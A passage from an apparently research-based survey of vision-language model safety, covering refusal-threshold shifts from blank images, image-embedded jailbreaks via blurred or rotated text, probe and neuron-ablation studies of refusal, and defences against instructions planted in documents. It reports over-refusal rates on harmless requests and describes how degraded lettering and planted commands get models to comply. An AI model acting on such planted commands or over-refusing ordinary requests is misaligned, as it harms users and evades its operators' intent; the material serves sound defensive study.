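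In 14 settings, refusals of harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly and always in the same direction, which is the pattern a moving threshold produces. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean's refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half, while its separation hardly changed. Pixtral-12B, by contrast, refused far fewer harmful requests but about as many harmless ones, so most of its change was a loss of separation. Separation changed clearly in half of all settings, falling in eight and rising in three.

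An earlier result also departs from the pattern. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image*, added a white image to typed prompts for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral. Refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests fell from 14.8% to 10.5%, while refusals of jailbreak prompts rose from 36.7% to 45.3%. By the formulas above, the threshold barely changed and d' rose from 0.71 to 1.13. But Xia and colleagues counted any harmless reply to a jailbreak prompt as a refusal, so part of the apparent improvement would be safety by failure if the image only disrupted some of the jailbreaks.

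### Why the direction may differ

The researchers do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. Safety training with images is one plausible cause. The researchers tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B released with VLGuard, a safety training dataset that includes images. The version trained on VLGuard became stricter with a blank image (+0.48), while the other, called Clean, became looser (−0.85).

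Two earlier studies fit this explanation. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, found that adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe replies to one set of harmful requests from 1.9% to 56.9%. After VLGuard training, the rate with a blank image was zero. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, measured how often models refuse safe instructions after such training. Adding a white image raised refusals from 17.6% to 42.2% in a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained on VLGuard, and from 38.0% to 48.7% in InternVL2.5-8B.

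Ding and colleagues point out that most answers to unsafe examples in VLGuard are short refusals that begin with an apology. A model trained on them could learn to associate images with refusing. But training data can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3.5-8B became less strict with its reasoning mode off (−0.26) and slightly stricter with it on (+0.15).

### Photographs, image size and filler text

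The effect also occurs with photographs. A single photograph used for every request produced nearly the same shifts as the blank white image across the 22 settings (r = 0.97). Twenty everyday photographs used in rotation gave similar results (r = 0.93), with some exceptions. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct's shift, for example, was +0.64 with the blank image but only +0.12 with the rotated photographs.

The researchers also varied the size and number of blank images in 17 settings. In the 15 that had shown a clear shift in the main test, neither change reversed the shift's direction. A small image usually had most of the effect of the standard one, but size mattered for some models. MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off shifted by −0.74 with the smallest image and −1.22 with the largest. Studies that change an image's dimensions along with its resolution or font size therefore need a blank image at each size.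 Song and colleagues' padding test partly served this purpose for Doubao and Qwen3-VL.

Adding an image also makes the input longer, which could itself change refusals. To test this, the researchers replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same length in tokens. In nine of the 15 settings with a clear shift, the filler had far less effect than the image, and in two it moved the threshold the other way. In the other four, it had about as much effect as the image or more. For Gemma-3-12B, the shift was +0.85 with filler and +0.65 with the image, so the model may have become stricter because the input was longer.

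### How a blank image reaches the decision

A language model's internal vectors for each word depend only on that word and what came before it. In 19 of the 22 settings, the image came after the request, so the model processed the words of the request exactly as it did without an image. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of those 19, and misreading the request cannot explain those shifts.

They then kept the image in the input but blocked everything after it from using its vectors. If the image affects refusals through the model's later processing, blocking should move the refusal rate back towards the rate for typed requests.

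| Model and requests | Typed only | Blank image | Blank image, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |

The block removed all or part of the effect in these four models. The result for a fifth, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, was unclear. With the block, MiMo-VL-7B refused more harmless requests than it did without an image, so the block may have side effects. The image also still takes up space in the input, which changes the positions of later tokens. The study did not control for this.

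Another test used a "refusal signal", a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. The researchers measured this signal at the end of the input, before the model wrote anything. In three of five models, the blank image moved the signal in the same direction as the refusal rate. The signal accounted for 56% of the change in refusal rate in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 81% in LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean. The signal did not move in the other two models, although their refusal rates changed.

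The strongest causal evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct alone. The researchers calculated the average change that a blank image made to the model's vector at the last input token. When they added this change to 100 harmless typed requests, refusals rose from 44 to 65. When they subtracted it from the same requests with a blank image, refusals fell from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. The change at this position therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect.

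All of these requests were typed, so the effect may be larger or smaller when the request appears in the image. The researchers also counted refusals without checking whether the other replies were harmful. Pixtral-12B's refusals of harmful requests fell by 24 points, so its harmful replies rose by at most that much.

### Does refusal depend on the text or the image?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, which also included blank images, concluded that whether a model refuses depends primarily on the request's text and not on the image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* calls this incorrect. Much of the disagreement comes from the papers' choice of requests.

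The safety-neurons researchers selected harmful requests that most of their models refused when typed. Without an image, refusal rates were already 79% to 99.6%, so they had little room to rise. The harmless questions came from a pool chosen because models nearly always answered them. A modest change in the refusal threshold affects few decisions about obviously harmful or harmless requests, but many more about borderline ones, which make up much of OR-Bench's harmless set.

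Averaging also hides opposite changes in individual models. Across the ten models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests was 92.6% without an image and 92.5% with a blank one, but Qwen3-VL-2B's rate rose from 85.6% to 95.6% and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's fell from 79.2% to 71.8%.

Applying the signal-detection formulas to the safety-neurons data brings its results closer to those of the blank-image study. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless questions rose from 6.1% to 15.3%. Combined with its results on harmful requests, this gives a threshold shift of +0.58, compared with +0.73 in the blank-image study. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the shift was +0.36 in the safety-neurons data and +0.52 in the blank-image study. The other three models that both studies tested without reasoning had smaller shifts in both.

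The safety-neurons conclusion is defensible for the requests it covers, and the paper applies it only to those. Even in the blank-image study, the text usually mattered more than the image. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones, and this gap was larger than the change the blank image caused in either group. But the word "primarily" in the conclusion still allows for an image effect large enough to distort a comparison of lettering styles. Refusal rates for those styles differed by at most four points when the harmful request was also typed.

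The studies disagree about photographs. In the safety-neurons data, models refused an average of 2.6% of harmless questions without an image, 4.6% with a blank image and 13.9% with an ordinary photograph. A blank image is therefore not always a good substitute for a picture with content.

### Over-refusal when the text is tilted or shrunk

For *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) rendered 1,200 harmful requests as images, along with 1,200 harmless counterparts made by replacing the harmful words, and asked 18 models to describe each image. They count a refusal as over-refusal even when the text in the image is harmful, because the typed request is innocent. The ideal reply describes the image and warns about the harmful text.

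The paper's tests covered rotation by 30–60°, smaller type, two kinds of background and a Chinese translation. The paper reports no results for cropping or for resizing the whole image, though its introduction mentions cropping and resizing. The table shows refusal rates for some of the tested changes, with averages calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful text, original | Rotated | Smaller type | Noisy background | Harmless text, original | Rotated | Smaller type |
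|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 63.5% | 70.2% | 86.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.7% | 18.5% | 20.6% | 17.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.0% | 72.1% | 87.5% | 79.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% | 31.2% |
| Average of 18 models | 30.6% | 20.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Rotation lowered refusals of harmful text for all 18 models, and smaller type lowered them for 15. These detailed results contradict the paper's summary, which states that most changes raised refusals.

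These drops in refusal could mean that the models became less cautious or that they read less of the text. A model that cannot read a tilted sentence can still describe it as black text on a white background, which counts as a direct answer. Ren and colleagues checked that an OCR program could read the images, but that does not show that each VLM could.

Signal detection also does not settle whether GPT-4.1 failed to read some rotated images or became less likely to refuse what it read. With rotation, its *c* rose from 0.79 to 1.19 and its d' fell only slightly, from 3.22 to 3.06, which looks like a higher threshold for refusing. But if GPT-4.1 had failed to read a fifth of the rotated images and treated the rest as before, it would have refused about 64% of the harmful texts and eight of the 1,200 harmless ones. It actually refused 63.5% and four, and the difference between eight and four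 is too small to rule out a reading failure.

Over-refusal of harmless text was rare except in Llama 4 Scout, whose rate nearly quadrupled with smaller type. Scout's rate may not reflect excess caution, because the judging rules counted a reply as a refusal if the model followed the instruction in the image instead of describing it. Ren and colleagues attribute most of Scout's errors on harmless images to following such instructions.

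The refusal rate for harmful text includes some replies that are ideal under the benchmark's criteria. GPT-5 Nano was counted as refusing 18.5% of the original harmful images, but most of those replies (15.4% of all images) described the image and gave a warning.

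## Measurements inside the models

With an open model, researchers can examine both the reply and the numbers the model computes to produce it. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer updates the vector of every token. Most of the evidence on text in images comes from linear probes, ablation and comparisons of attention.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that sorts the vectors from one layer into two groups, such as harmful and harmless. For a vector *h*, it calculates

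p = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ converts the result to a probability. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains information that separates the groups, but the model may not use that information. Probes also learn shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were over 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data and lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones.

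Researchers use ablation to test whether a neuron, a single number that a layer computes, helps cause refusals. They fix the neuron at a neutral value, such as its average on harmless requests, and check whether the model then refuses less often.

Attention weights determine how much information each token's vector takes from other tokens. Researchers can compare the weights on an image's harmful words with those on the rest of the image. A low weight suggests a region had little influence, but the weights don't show what information moved or whether later layers used it.

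### Word meanings in image vectors

In May 2025, Ren and colleagues matched LLaVA-1.5's image vectors to words in its vocabulary. The matches included words from the written request, such as "illegal" and "method". This comparison uses the tested model's own vectors, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues calculated embedding distance with separate models. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) explains that any meaning found this way must come from the encoder and connector, because the comparison takes place before the language model processes the image.

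Because LLaVA-1.5 could not copy out the text, Ren and colleagues conclude that it picks up meaning without recognising the words. A simpler explanation is that its encoder recognised some of the words. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that probes on the last layer of other CLIP encoders identified a word printed on a photograph over 99% of the time. Those probes only chose from a fixed set of labels, which is much easier than transcribing a sentence. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) also found that encoders recognise text first and connect it to matching visual concepts only in their deepest layers.

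For Llama 3.2 Vision, Ren and colleagues had a second language model summarise the nearest words, which found a theme related to the request. This is weaker evidence, because a language model might find a theme in almost any list of words. Ren and colleagues illustrate both results with the same image and give no comparison with an image of unrelated text, which would show how often relevant words appear by chance.

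With such a control, the method could help show whether a model that refuses to transcribe an image, as Llama 3.2 Vision did, has encoded the words in the image. But finding a word in the image vectors would not show that the word influenced the reply.

### Where models read text

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, investigated where text in images enters the language model. They took photographs with signs, labels and screens, made copies with the text painted out, and calculated how the model's internal vectors differed between the originals and the copies. They then removed the main directions of difference from one layer at a time and measured how well the model could still read.

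| Model | Most sensitive layer | Depth in the model | Fall in reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 18 | 50% | 69.6 points |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 25% | 44.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 6% | 75.3 points |

Qwen3-VL adds image information at several layers, while the other two add it all at the start, which may explain the difference in depth. The most sensitive layer also depends on the material. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it was layer 30 on a general OCR benchmark and layer 4 on infographics.

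These results are causal, but the intervention sometimes affected more than reading. In InternVL3.5-4B, it also lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2% to 25.0%. In Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy on those questions fell by only two points when Steinberg and Gal intervened on layers 17 to 19.

Damage to a model's reading can make it produce a wrong word instead of a gap. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) describes tests on MinerU2.5, a model that transcribes documents. The researchers disabled the 20 attention heads (the units that calculate attention weights) most involved in reading. The model then copied "eleven" as "twelve" and, in a table, "Forbidden" as "Allowed".

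None of these experiments included harmful requests, so they show where models read but not where they decide to refuse.

### When harmful text registers

Song and colleagues used probes to study why lower resolution led to more harmful help. They collected 120 harmful typed texts and 120 harmless counterparts, trained one probe per layer on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. They then applied the probes to images without further training.

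The probes classified clear images of harmful requests as harmful from the early layers onward. In degraded images, harmful requests looked harmless in the early layers and became distinguishable from harmless ones only in deeper layers. Song and colleagues interpret this delay as evidence of cognitive overload, in which the harm becomes detectable too late for safeguards in the early layers to act on it.

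The paper doesn't name the model it probed. It must be one whose internal vectors were accessible, and may be Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which the paper used for a separate plot of internal vectors. The probes therefore cannot show whether the same delay occurs in Claude or GPT-4.1.

The paper is also unclear about which token was probed. It calls this the "last token", but in one place defines it as the last token of the model's response. The vector at that token would reflect what the model has written. If the model refused the harmful training texts and answered the harmless ones, the probes could have learned to detect refusals instead of harmful content. They would then classify clear images as harmful because the model refused them, and degraded images as harmless because it complied. In the deeper layers, the probes might instead pick up the harmful content of the model's answer.

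Probing the last token of the input would not fully solve this problem. *COSMIC* (2025) looks for signs of refusal in the tokens just after a request because those tokens reflect the coming answer more than the request's content. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness at the request's final token and refusal later, but they withdrew their own attempt to separate the two with a probe. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that even a blank image can shift the refusal signal at the last input token.

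A better test would include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. A probe for harmful content should group these requests by content, regardless of whether the model answers them. Adding harmless text at the same low resolution would show whether blur causes a probe trained on typed text to classify any request as harmless.

Song and colleagues' explanation also depends on safeguards acting in early layers, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) supports it, placing the layers most involved in safety before those where the model understands the input, around layer 15. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, changing the middle layers lowered the attack success rate (ASR) most. The difference was small for Qwen2.5-VL, whose ASR was 11.5% after changes to the middle layers,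 12.1% for the early layers and 13.8% for the late ones.

Steinberg and Gal found that Qwen3-VL-4B depends most on text from photographs about halfway through its layers. If the larger Qwen3-VL models work similarly, their early layers may have little text to check even when the image is clear, which would be another difficulty for early detection. But this does not rule out early detection, because some information could arrive well before the most sensitive layer.

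The probe results are correlations. To test whether the delay causes compliance, researchers could run the model on a degraded image and replace the last input token's vector at one layer with the vector from the same layer for a clear image. If doing this at an early layer restored refusal, and random changes of the same size did not, the delay would be a more convincing explanation for the compliance.

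### Neurons that cause refusal

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* used ablation to look for neurons that cause refusal in ten open models, starting with typed requests. Probes narrowed about a million neurons per model to roughly 2,000 candidates. The researchers then ablated up to 500 of these one at a time, setting each to its average value on harmless requests, and measured whether the model became less likely to begin its reply with a standard refusal phrase. A neuron passed if its effect was clearly larger than that of 300 control neurons.

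The researchers repeated the search twice with the confirmed neurons switched off, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons over the three rounds. They then ran the same search with harmful pictures and a neutral typed prompt.

The table shows the results of ablating each group and giving the models harmful typed requests. The refusal rates are averages over the study's eight image conditions. The last row is calculated from the published results.

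| Model | Refusal rate before | Text neurons | Change after ablation | Visual neurons | Change after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93.0% | 48 | −87.0 points | 4 | −0.8 points |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 72.5% | 51 | −65.0 points | 0 | – |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.3% | 77 | −48.9 points | 9 | −0.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.0% | 73 | −27.0 points | 1 | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3% | 100 | −8.0 points | 9 | −0.6 points |
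| Average of ten models | 91.8% | 88 | −42.9 points | 4 | +0.6 points |

In each of the ten models, the search found 48 to 130 text neurons and 0 to 9 visual neurons. Ablating the text neurons hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test in the seven models tested, so the drop in refusals probably did not come from general damage to the models.

The visual neurons had no consistent effect. When the typed prompt was neutral and the image was a harmful picture, ablating them changed refusal by −6.9 to +24.0 points. Ablating the text neurons in the same test lowered refusal by 20 points on average. The groups differ greatly in size, so a smaller effect from the visual neurons is unsurprising. Ablating the one visual neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by 40 points on pictures from the collection used in the search, but the effect disappeared on a new set. The search may have found neurons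 that respond to features of particular pictures.

#### A shared pathway for typed and embedded text

These results suggest that models refuse text in images when it reaches the pathway that processes typed text. The model may convert words in an image into vectors similar to those of typed words, which then activate the text neurons. That would explain why, with the neutral prompt, the models refused requests written in images more often than harmful pictures. Making the words harder to read could therefore also weaken refusal, even if the model still understood enough to help.

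The ablations are good causal evidence about the text neurons' role in refusing typed requests, but their role in refusing text embedded in an image is an inference. The researchers report no ablation for the neutral prompt with lettering, where the harmful request appears only in the image. In the lettering tests they do report, the user also typed the harmful request, which could activate the text neurons by itself.

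Removing the neurons also changes how some models phrase a refusal more than whether they refuse. On 200 typed requests, removing them cut Qwen3.5-9B's use of standard refusal phrases by 30.5 points, but its refusal rate as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 7.5 points. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the two measures fell almost equally, by 22.5 and 21.0 points. The search method may contribute to the gap because it selected neurons by their effect on the first word of a refusal.

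#### The weaker evidence from directions

The researchers also looked in the models' internal vectors for directions that separate harmful from harmless inputs. They removed increasing numbers of these directions and counted refusals by keyword. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model with a published random control.

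| Directions removed | Typed requests | Random control | Harmful pictures | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 points | −1 point | −33 points | −11 points |
| 50 | −6 points | −3 points | −53 points | −25 points |
| 100 | −7 points | −3 points | −43 points | −16 points |

The paper concludes that about five directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. For typed requests, however, the chosen directions lowered refusal by only three to four points more than random ones did. The effect levels off early, but near zero, so the directions probably missed most of what causes refusal. In the same model, ablating 105 text neurons lowered judged refusal of similar requests by 21 points.

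The results for pictures exceed the random control by more, but they do not show how the model handles embedded text.

### Attention to harmful words

Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, suggest that models comply with harmful requests in images partly because they attend too little to the harmful parts. For each part of an image, they measured the strongest attention weight from any word in the typed prompt, averaged over the three heads with the highest weights. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weights on harmful words were low in both of their examples with text in the image, one from *MM-SafetyBench* and one from *FigStep*. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt did not help, but adding a short written description of the image raised the weights.

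They also compared harmful *FigStep* images with harmless versions, such as one with a request for pizza dough instructions, using the same typed prompt. The model's vectors for the two groups overlapped heavily. The groups separated better when the prompt included a description of the image, and better still when it also included a safety instruction.

Park and colleagues attribute the overlap to weak attention to the image. But LLaVA-1.5 may have separated the groups poorly because it couldn't read the text, since it could not copy out the lettering in Ren and colleagues' test. The description also had to include any text in the image, so the model received the harmful words in typed form, which could improve separation even if its attention to the image stayed the same.

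The evidence on lettering is therefore correlational, and the attention maps cover only two images in one early model. Researchers could test the explanation by taking a model that can read the harmful words, increasing its attention to them without adding a description, and measuring whether it refuses more often.

How strongly a model attends to text in an image may also depend on the task. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that the attention heads most involved in reading focus on text when the prompt asks for a transcription, but can focus on animals or objects under other prompts. A model might therefore attend strongly to a harmful sentence when asked to copy it and weakly when asked about something else in the image.

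### Handwriting and rotation

None of these measurements shows how handwriting or rotation affects the internal path to refusal. Song and colleagues applied their probes only to clear and low-resolution images. The neuron researchers included handwritten and poster lettering, but they published only the average ablation results across all eight image conditions, and the harmful request was also typed in every condition.

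*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) compares the internal vectors of one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, when it reads text rotated by 180° and when it has to predict how upright text would read after that rotation. The experiment studied the model's ability to imagine a rotation, not its response to harmful requests.

The neuron researchers already have most of what they need to fill the gap for handwriting. They could ablate the text neurons while the model answers the neutral prompt with plain, handwritten and poster versions of each request, then add rotated versions. They would also need to measure how active the neurons are before ablation and have the model transcribe each image. If a model transcribed a tilted request correctly while its text neurons stayed inactive, it probably didn't fail to refuse because it couldn't read the text.

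## Tests of safeguards that transcribe, render or screen the text

Some models that refuse a typed request will help when the same request appears in a blurred image. One possible remedy is to transcribe the image's text before the model decides how to respond.

### Copy, judge, then answer

In May 2026, Song and colleagues tested a safeguard of this kind that needs only a change to the typed prompt. The model works through three steps in one reply:

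1. Copy out the text in the image exactly, including any typos and distortions.
2. Judge whether the copied text contains harmful, illegal or unethical instructions, and whether its final question is itself harmful.
3. Refuse if either is true, and otherwise answer.

The design follows from their cognitive overload hypothesis, because it separates reading from checking. If *I* is the image, *T* the transcript, *S* the safety judgement and *R* the response, they describe the process as

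P(R, S, T | I) = P(T | I) × P(S | T) × P(R | S, T)

In this formula, the judgement depends only on the transcript, so blur can affect it only through copying errors. But in the test, the image stayed in the model's input throughout the reply, so the model could still use it in the last two steps, whose true probabilities are P(S | T, I) and P(R | S, T, I). To match the formula, a service would have to send the transcript to a separate model call without the image.

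For Qwen3-VL-235B at its most vulnerable resolution, the safeguard cut the attack success rate (ASR) from about 67% to 4%. The model's ASR on the same role-play prompts in typed form was 31.4%. If transcription only made the model respond as it does to typed text, the ASR should have fallen to about 31%, so the rest of the drop probably came from the instruction to judge the text for harm. Testing that instruction without the transcription step would show how much each contributes.

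When the text was clear, fewer attacks succeeded even without the safeguard. On images with altered lettering at 300 dots per inch, the safeguard lowered the success rate of attacks on Doubao from 3.8% to 1.0%.

#### Harmless documents and borderline requests

Song and colleagues also ran the safeguard on 300 harmless document tasks to check for over-refusal. Qwen3-VL, Doubao and GPT-4.1 refused none of them, so the true refusal rate for similar documents is probably below about 1%.

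Their answers also matched the reference answers more closely. On a text-similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.39 to 0.55 and GPT-4.1's from 0.21 to 0.36. Extra words lower the score, so some of the gain may come from changes in phrasing.

Ordinary documents rarely contain anything that resembles a harmful request. A stricter test for mistaken refusals would use harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a stalled computer process. Some models already refuse many of these without a safeguard, and an instruction to look for harm could make them refuse more.

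#### When the copy is wrong

The safeguard also depends on an accurate transcript. At the resolution where it was most vulnerable, Doubao copied only 69% of words correctly. Models often guess at words they cannot read. If a model replaces a harmful word with a harmless one that fits the sentence, the judgement step will approve the request. An answer based on the transcript would be harmless, but the model still has the image and might recover the original meaning while it writes the answer. The instruction to keep typos may reduce such substitutions.

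The three steps made replies 102% longer on average, which roughly doubles the cost of output and delays the answer. GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3-VL followed the steps in every reply.

### Safety instructions that worked less well

Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, found much smaller benefits from safety instructions. They tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before a final answer, on 100 images from *FigStep*. Their first instruction said only that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. The table shows the ASR with that instruction.

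| Model | Request typed | Request in an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

LLaVA-CoT gave harmful help on about half of the images even when told to refuse. The comparison with typed requests is uneven for this model because it does not use its multimodal reasoning mode without an image. The other two models show a gap between images and typed requests in the same direction.

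Yousaf and colleagues then tried five other instructions on LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. The first told the model to treat text in an image as if the user had typed it, and the second warned about a known attack format. The third asked the model to copy out the text, state the full request and decide whether answering could help someone cause harm. The fourth listed prohibited topics, and the fifth was a short reminder to consider harm before answering.

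The lowest ASR was still 22.9% for R1-OneVision and 25.2% for LLaVA-CoT. The copying instruction, which closely resembles Song and colleagues' safeguard, must therefore have left each model's ASR at least that high. With about 100 images, each figure has a margin of error of around eight percentage points.

#### Why the results may differ

The models' existing safety training is one likely reason. Copying a request into text helps little if the model would also comply with the text. Without any safety instruction, LLaVA-CoT gave harmful help with 55.6% of the requests even when they were typed. In Song and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL complied with none of the plain typed requests.

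Model size may also matter, because smaller models may skip steps or give answers that contradict their own reasoning. LLaVA-CoT has 11 billion parameters and R1-OneVision has 7 billion, compared with 235 billion for the largest Qwen3-VL. Yousaf and colleagues found that prompts that made a model's reasoning safer did not reliably make its final answer safer, so a model can copy out a request, identify it as harmful and still help.

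The choice of requests could explain much of the remaining ASR. If the 100 images covered *FigStep*'s ten topics equally and a model answered only the requests for legal, financial and health advice, its ASR would be 30%, close to the best results here. The instruction that listed prohibited topics included all three kinds of advice, so results by topic would help test this explanation.

Poor legibility is a less likely cause. *FigStep* uses large, clean print, whereas Song and colleagues' safeguard had to deal with blurred text.

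#### Judging harmless requests in images

Yousaf and colleagues also ran a test close to the missing check on borderline requests. They rendered harmless but alarming-sounding requests from XSTest, a public collection, each on a white background. They then asked each model to extract the text and then say whether the request was safe. These tasks correspond to the first two steps of the transcribe-first safeguard.

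LLaVA-CoT wrongly judged 25.2% of the requests unsafe, and R1-OneVision 20.0%. Larger models may do better, but with error rates this high, a perfect score on ordinary documents is not enough. Some errors may come from misreading, since the published rates do not separate transcription errors from errors of judgement.

The researchers' own solution was to train the models on safe reasoning and refusals that the models had written under guidance. This cut the attack success rate on *FigStep* from 81.2% to 2.0% for LLaVA-CoT and from 69.8% to 0.4% for R1-OneVision. It also made the models more likely to treat the harmless XSTest images as unsafe, raising their error rates to 34.6% and 30.1%, respectively.

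### Instructions planted in documents

A different danger arises when an assistant reads a document that someone else wrote. The document may contain an instruction the user never requested, such as a command to add a line to the answer. The safe response here is to ignore the instruction and complete the user's task.

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 89 documents containing commands to add a line or change the format of the answer. The model carried out 70.96% of these commands in typed documents, 41.80% in OCR transcripts of the pages and 1.11% in page images.

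Transcription therefore made this model far more likely to obey a planted instruction, although it made another Qwen model less likely to help with a harmful request. The two results are compatible because the safeguards depend on different behaviours, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Models have learned both mostly from typed examples, so a transcript may give a planted command more influence and also help a model recognise harm. A check for harm would not catch a planted command to add a harmless line.

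Song and colleagues had the models transcribe the text themselves and kept the image available, whereas Liu and colleagues replaced the image with OCR output. Neither study tested whether writing its own transcript makes a model more likely to obey planted commands. A service could try to avoid the problem by sending the transcript only to a separate safety check and giving the main model the original image.

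#### Exceptions to the pattern

The very low rate for images does not apply to every model or command. The next table shows how often models carried out commands in the full set of 191 documents.

| Model | Command | Typed document | Page image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Add a line | 73.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Replace the answer | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Add a line | 94.0% | 47.3% |
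| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Replace the answer | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | Add a line | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Add a line | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Qwen usually ignored a command to add a line to its answer but followed most commands to replace the whole answer. Gemini did the reverse. A test with only one kind of command could therefore make either model look much safer than it is.

Attackers can also try more than once. When Liu and colleagues put the command on a separate page and allowed eight wordings, at least one formatting command succeeded on every test document with Qwen, whether it was typed or rendered as an image. For commands to add a line, the gap in success rate between typed text and images shrank from 37 percentage points to 3. With GPT-5-nano, a clear gap remained even after eight attempts.

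When the user gave permission to follow the source's instruction, Gemini carried out 100% of the commands to add a line or change the format, whether they appeared in images or text. This suggests that difficulty reading the images was not its main obstacle.

#### Removing a command from a page

Liu and colleagues also tested how Qwen's language model gets the command from an image. They blocked the rest of the input from attending to the vectors at the command's location. For commands to add a line, exact success fell from 90.6% to zero in typed documents, but only from 53.1% to 46.9% in images. Blocking attention to the whole page reduced success in images to zero.

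The image encoder had evidently spread information about the command to vectors for other parts of the page. A safeguard that finds a suspicious sentence and discards only the vectors at that location could therefore fail. Painting over the sentence before encoding the image should work better, because the encoder would then have no command to spread.

### Turning untrusted text into an image

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang and colleagues propose a defence based on the difference in how models treat typed and rendered instructions. Their method, Pictionary, turns uploaded documents and the results of web searches and other tools into images of black text on a white background. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay typed, so the model should give them more weight than the rendered text.

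Six models followed nearly all simple instructions, whether typed or shown in an image, when each appeared alone. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one. The gap therefore reflects a bias toward typed instructions rather than an inability to read images.

The main experiments covered ten models and two benchmarks. One benchmark put the planted instruction in a document from the user. The other, AgentDojo, put it in information that an assistant retrieved while completing a task. The table shows how often the planted instructions succeeded with the fixed attack wordings.

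| Model | Document, typed → image | AgentDojo, typed → image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0.0% | 29.2% → 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% |

Rendering never raised the attack success rate, but some models remained vulnerable. Stronger attacks widened the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task, and counted a case as compromised if any attack worked. On AgentDojo banking tasks, rendering lowered the share of compromised cases from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

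#### What rendering costs

A model that cannot read the rendered document will ignore any command in it, but it will also fail the user's task. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured both successful attacks and task performance. On the document benchmark, the share of tasks with fully correct answers fell by at most 1.3 percentage points for any model, so an inability to read the documents does not explain the drop in successful attacks. On AgentDojo, the change in completed tasks ranged from a loss of 14.4 points for Grok 4.3 to a gain of 9.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

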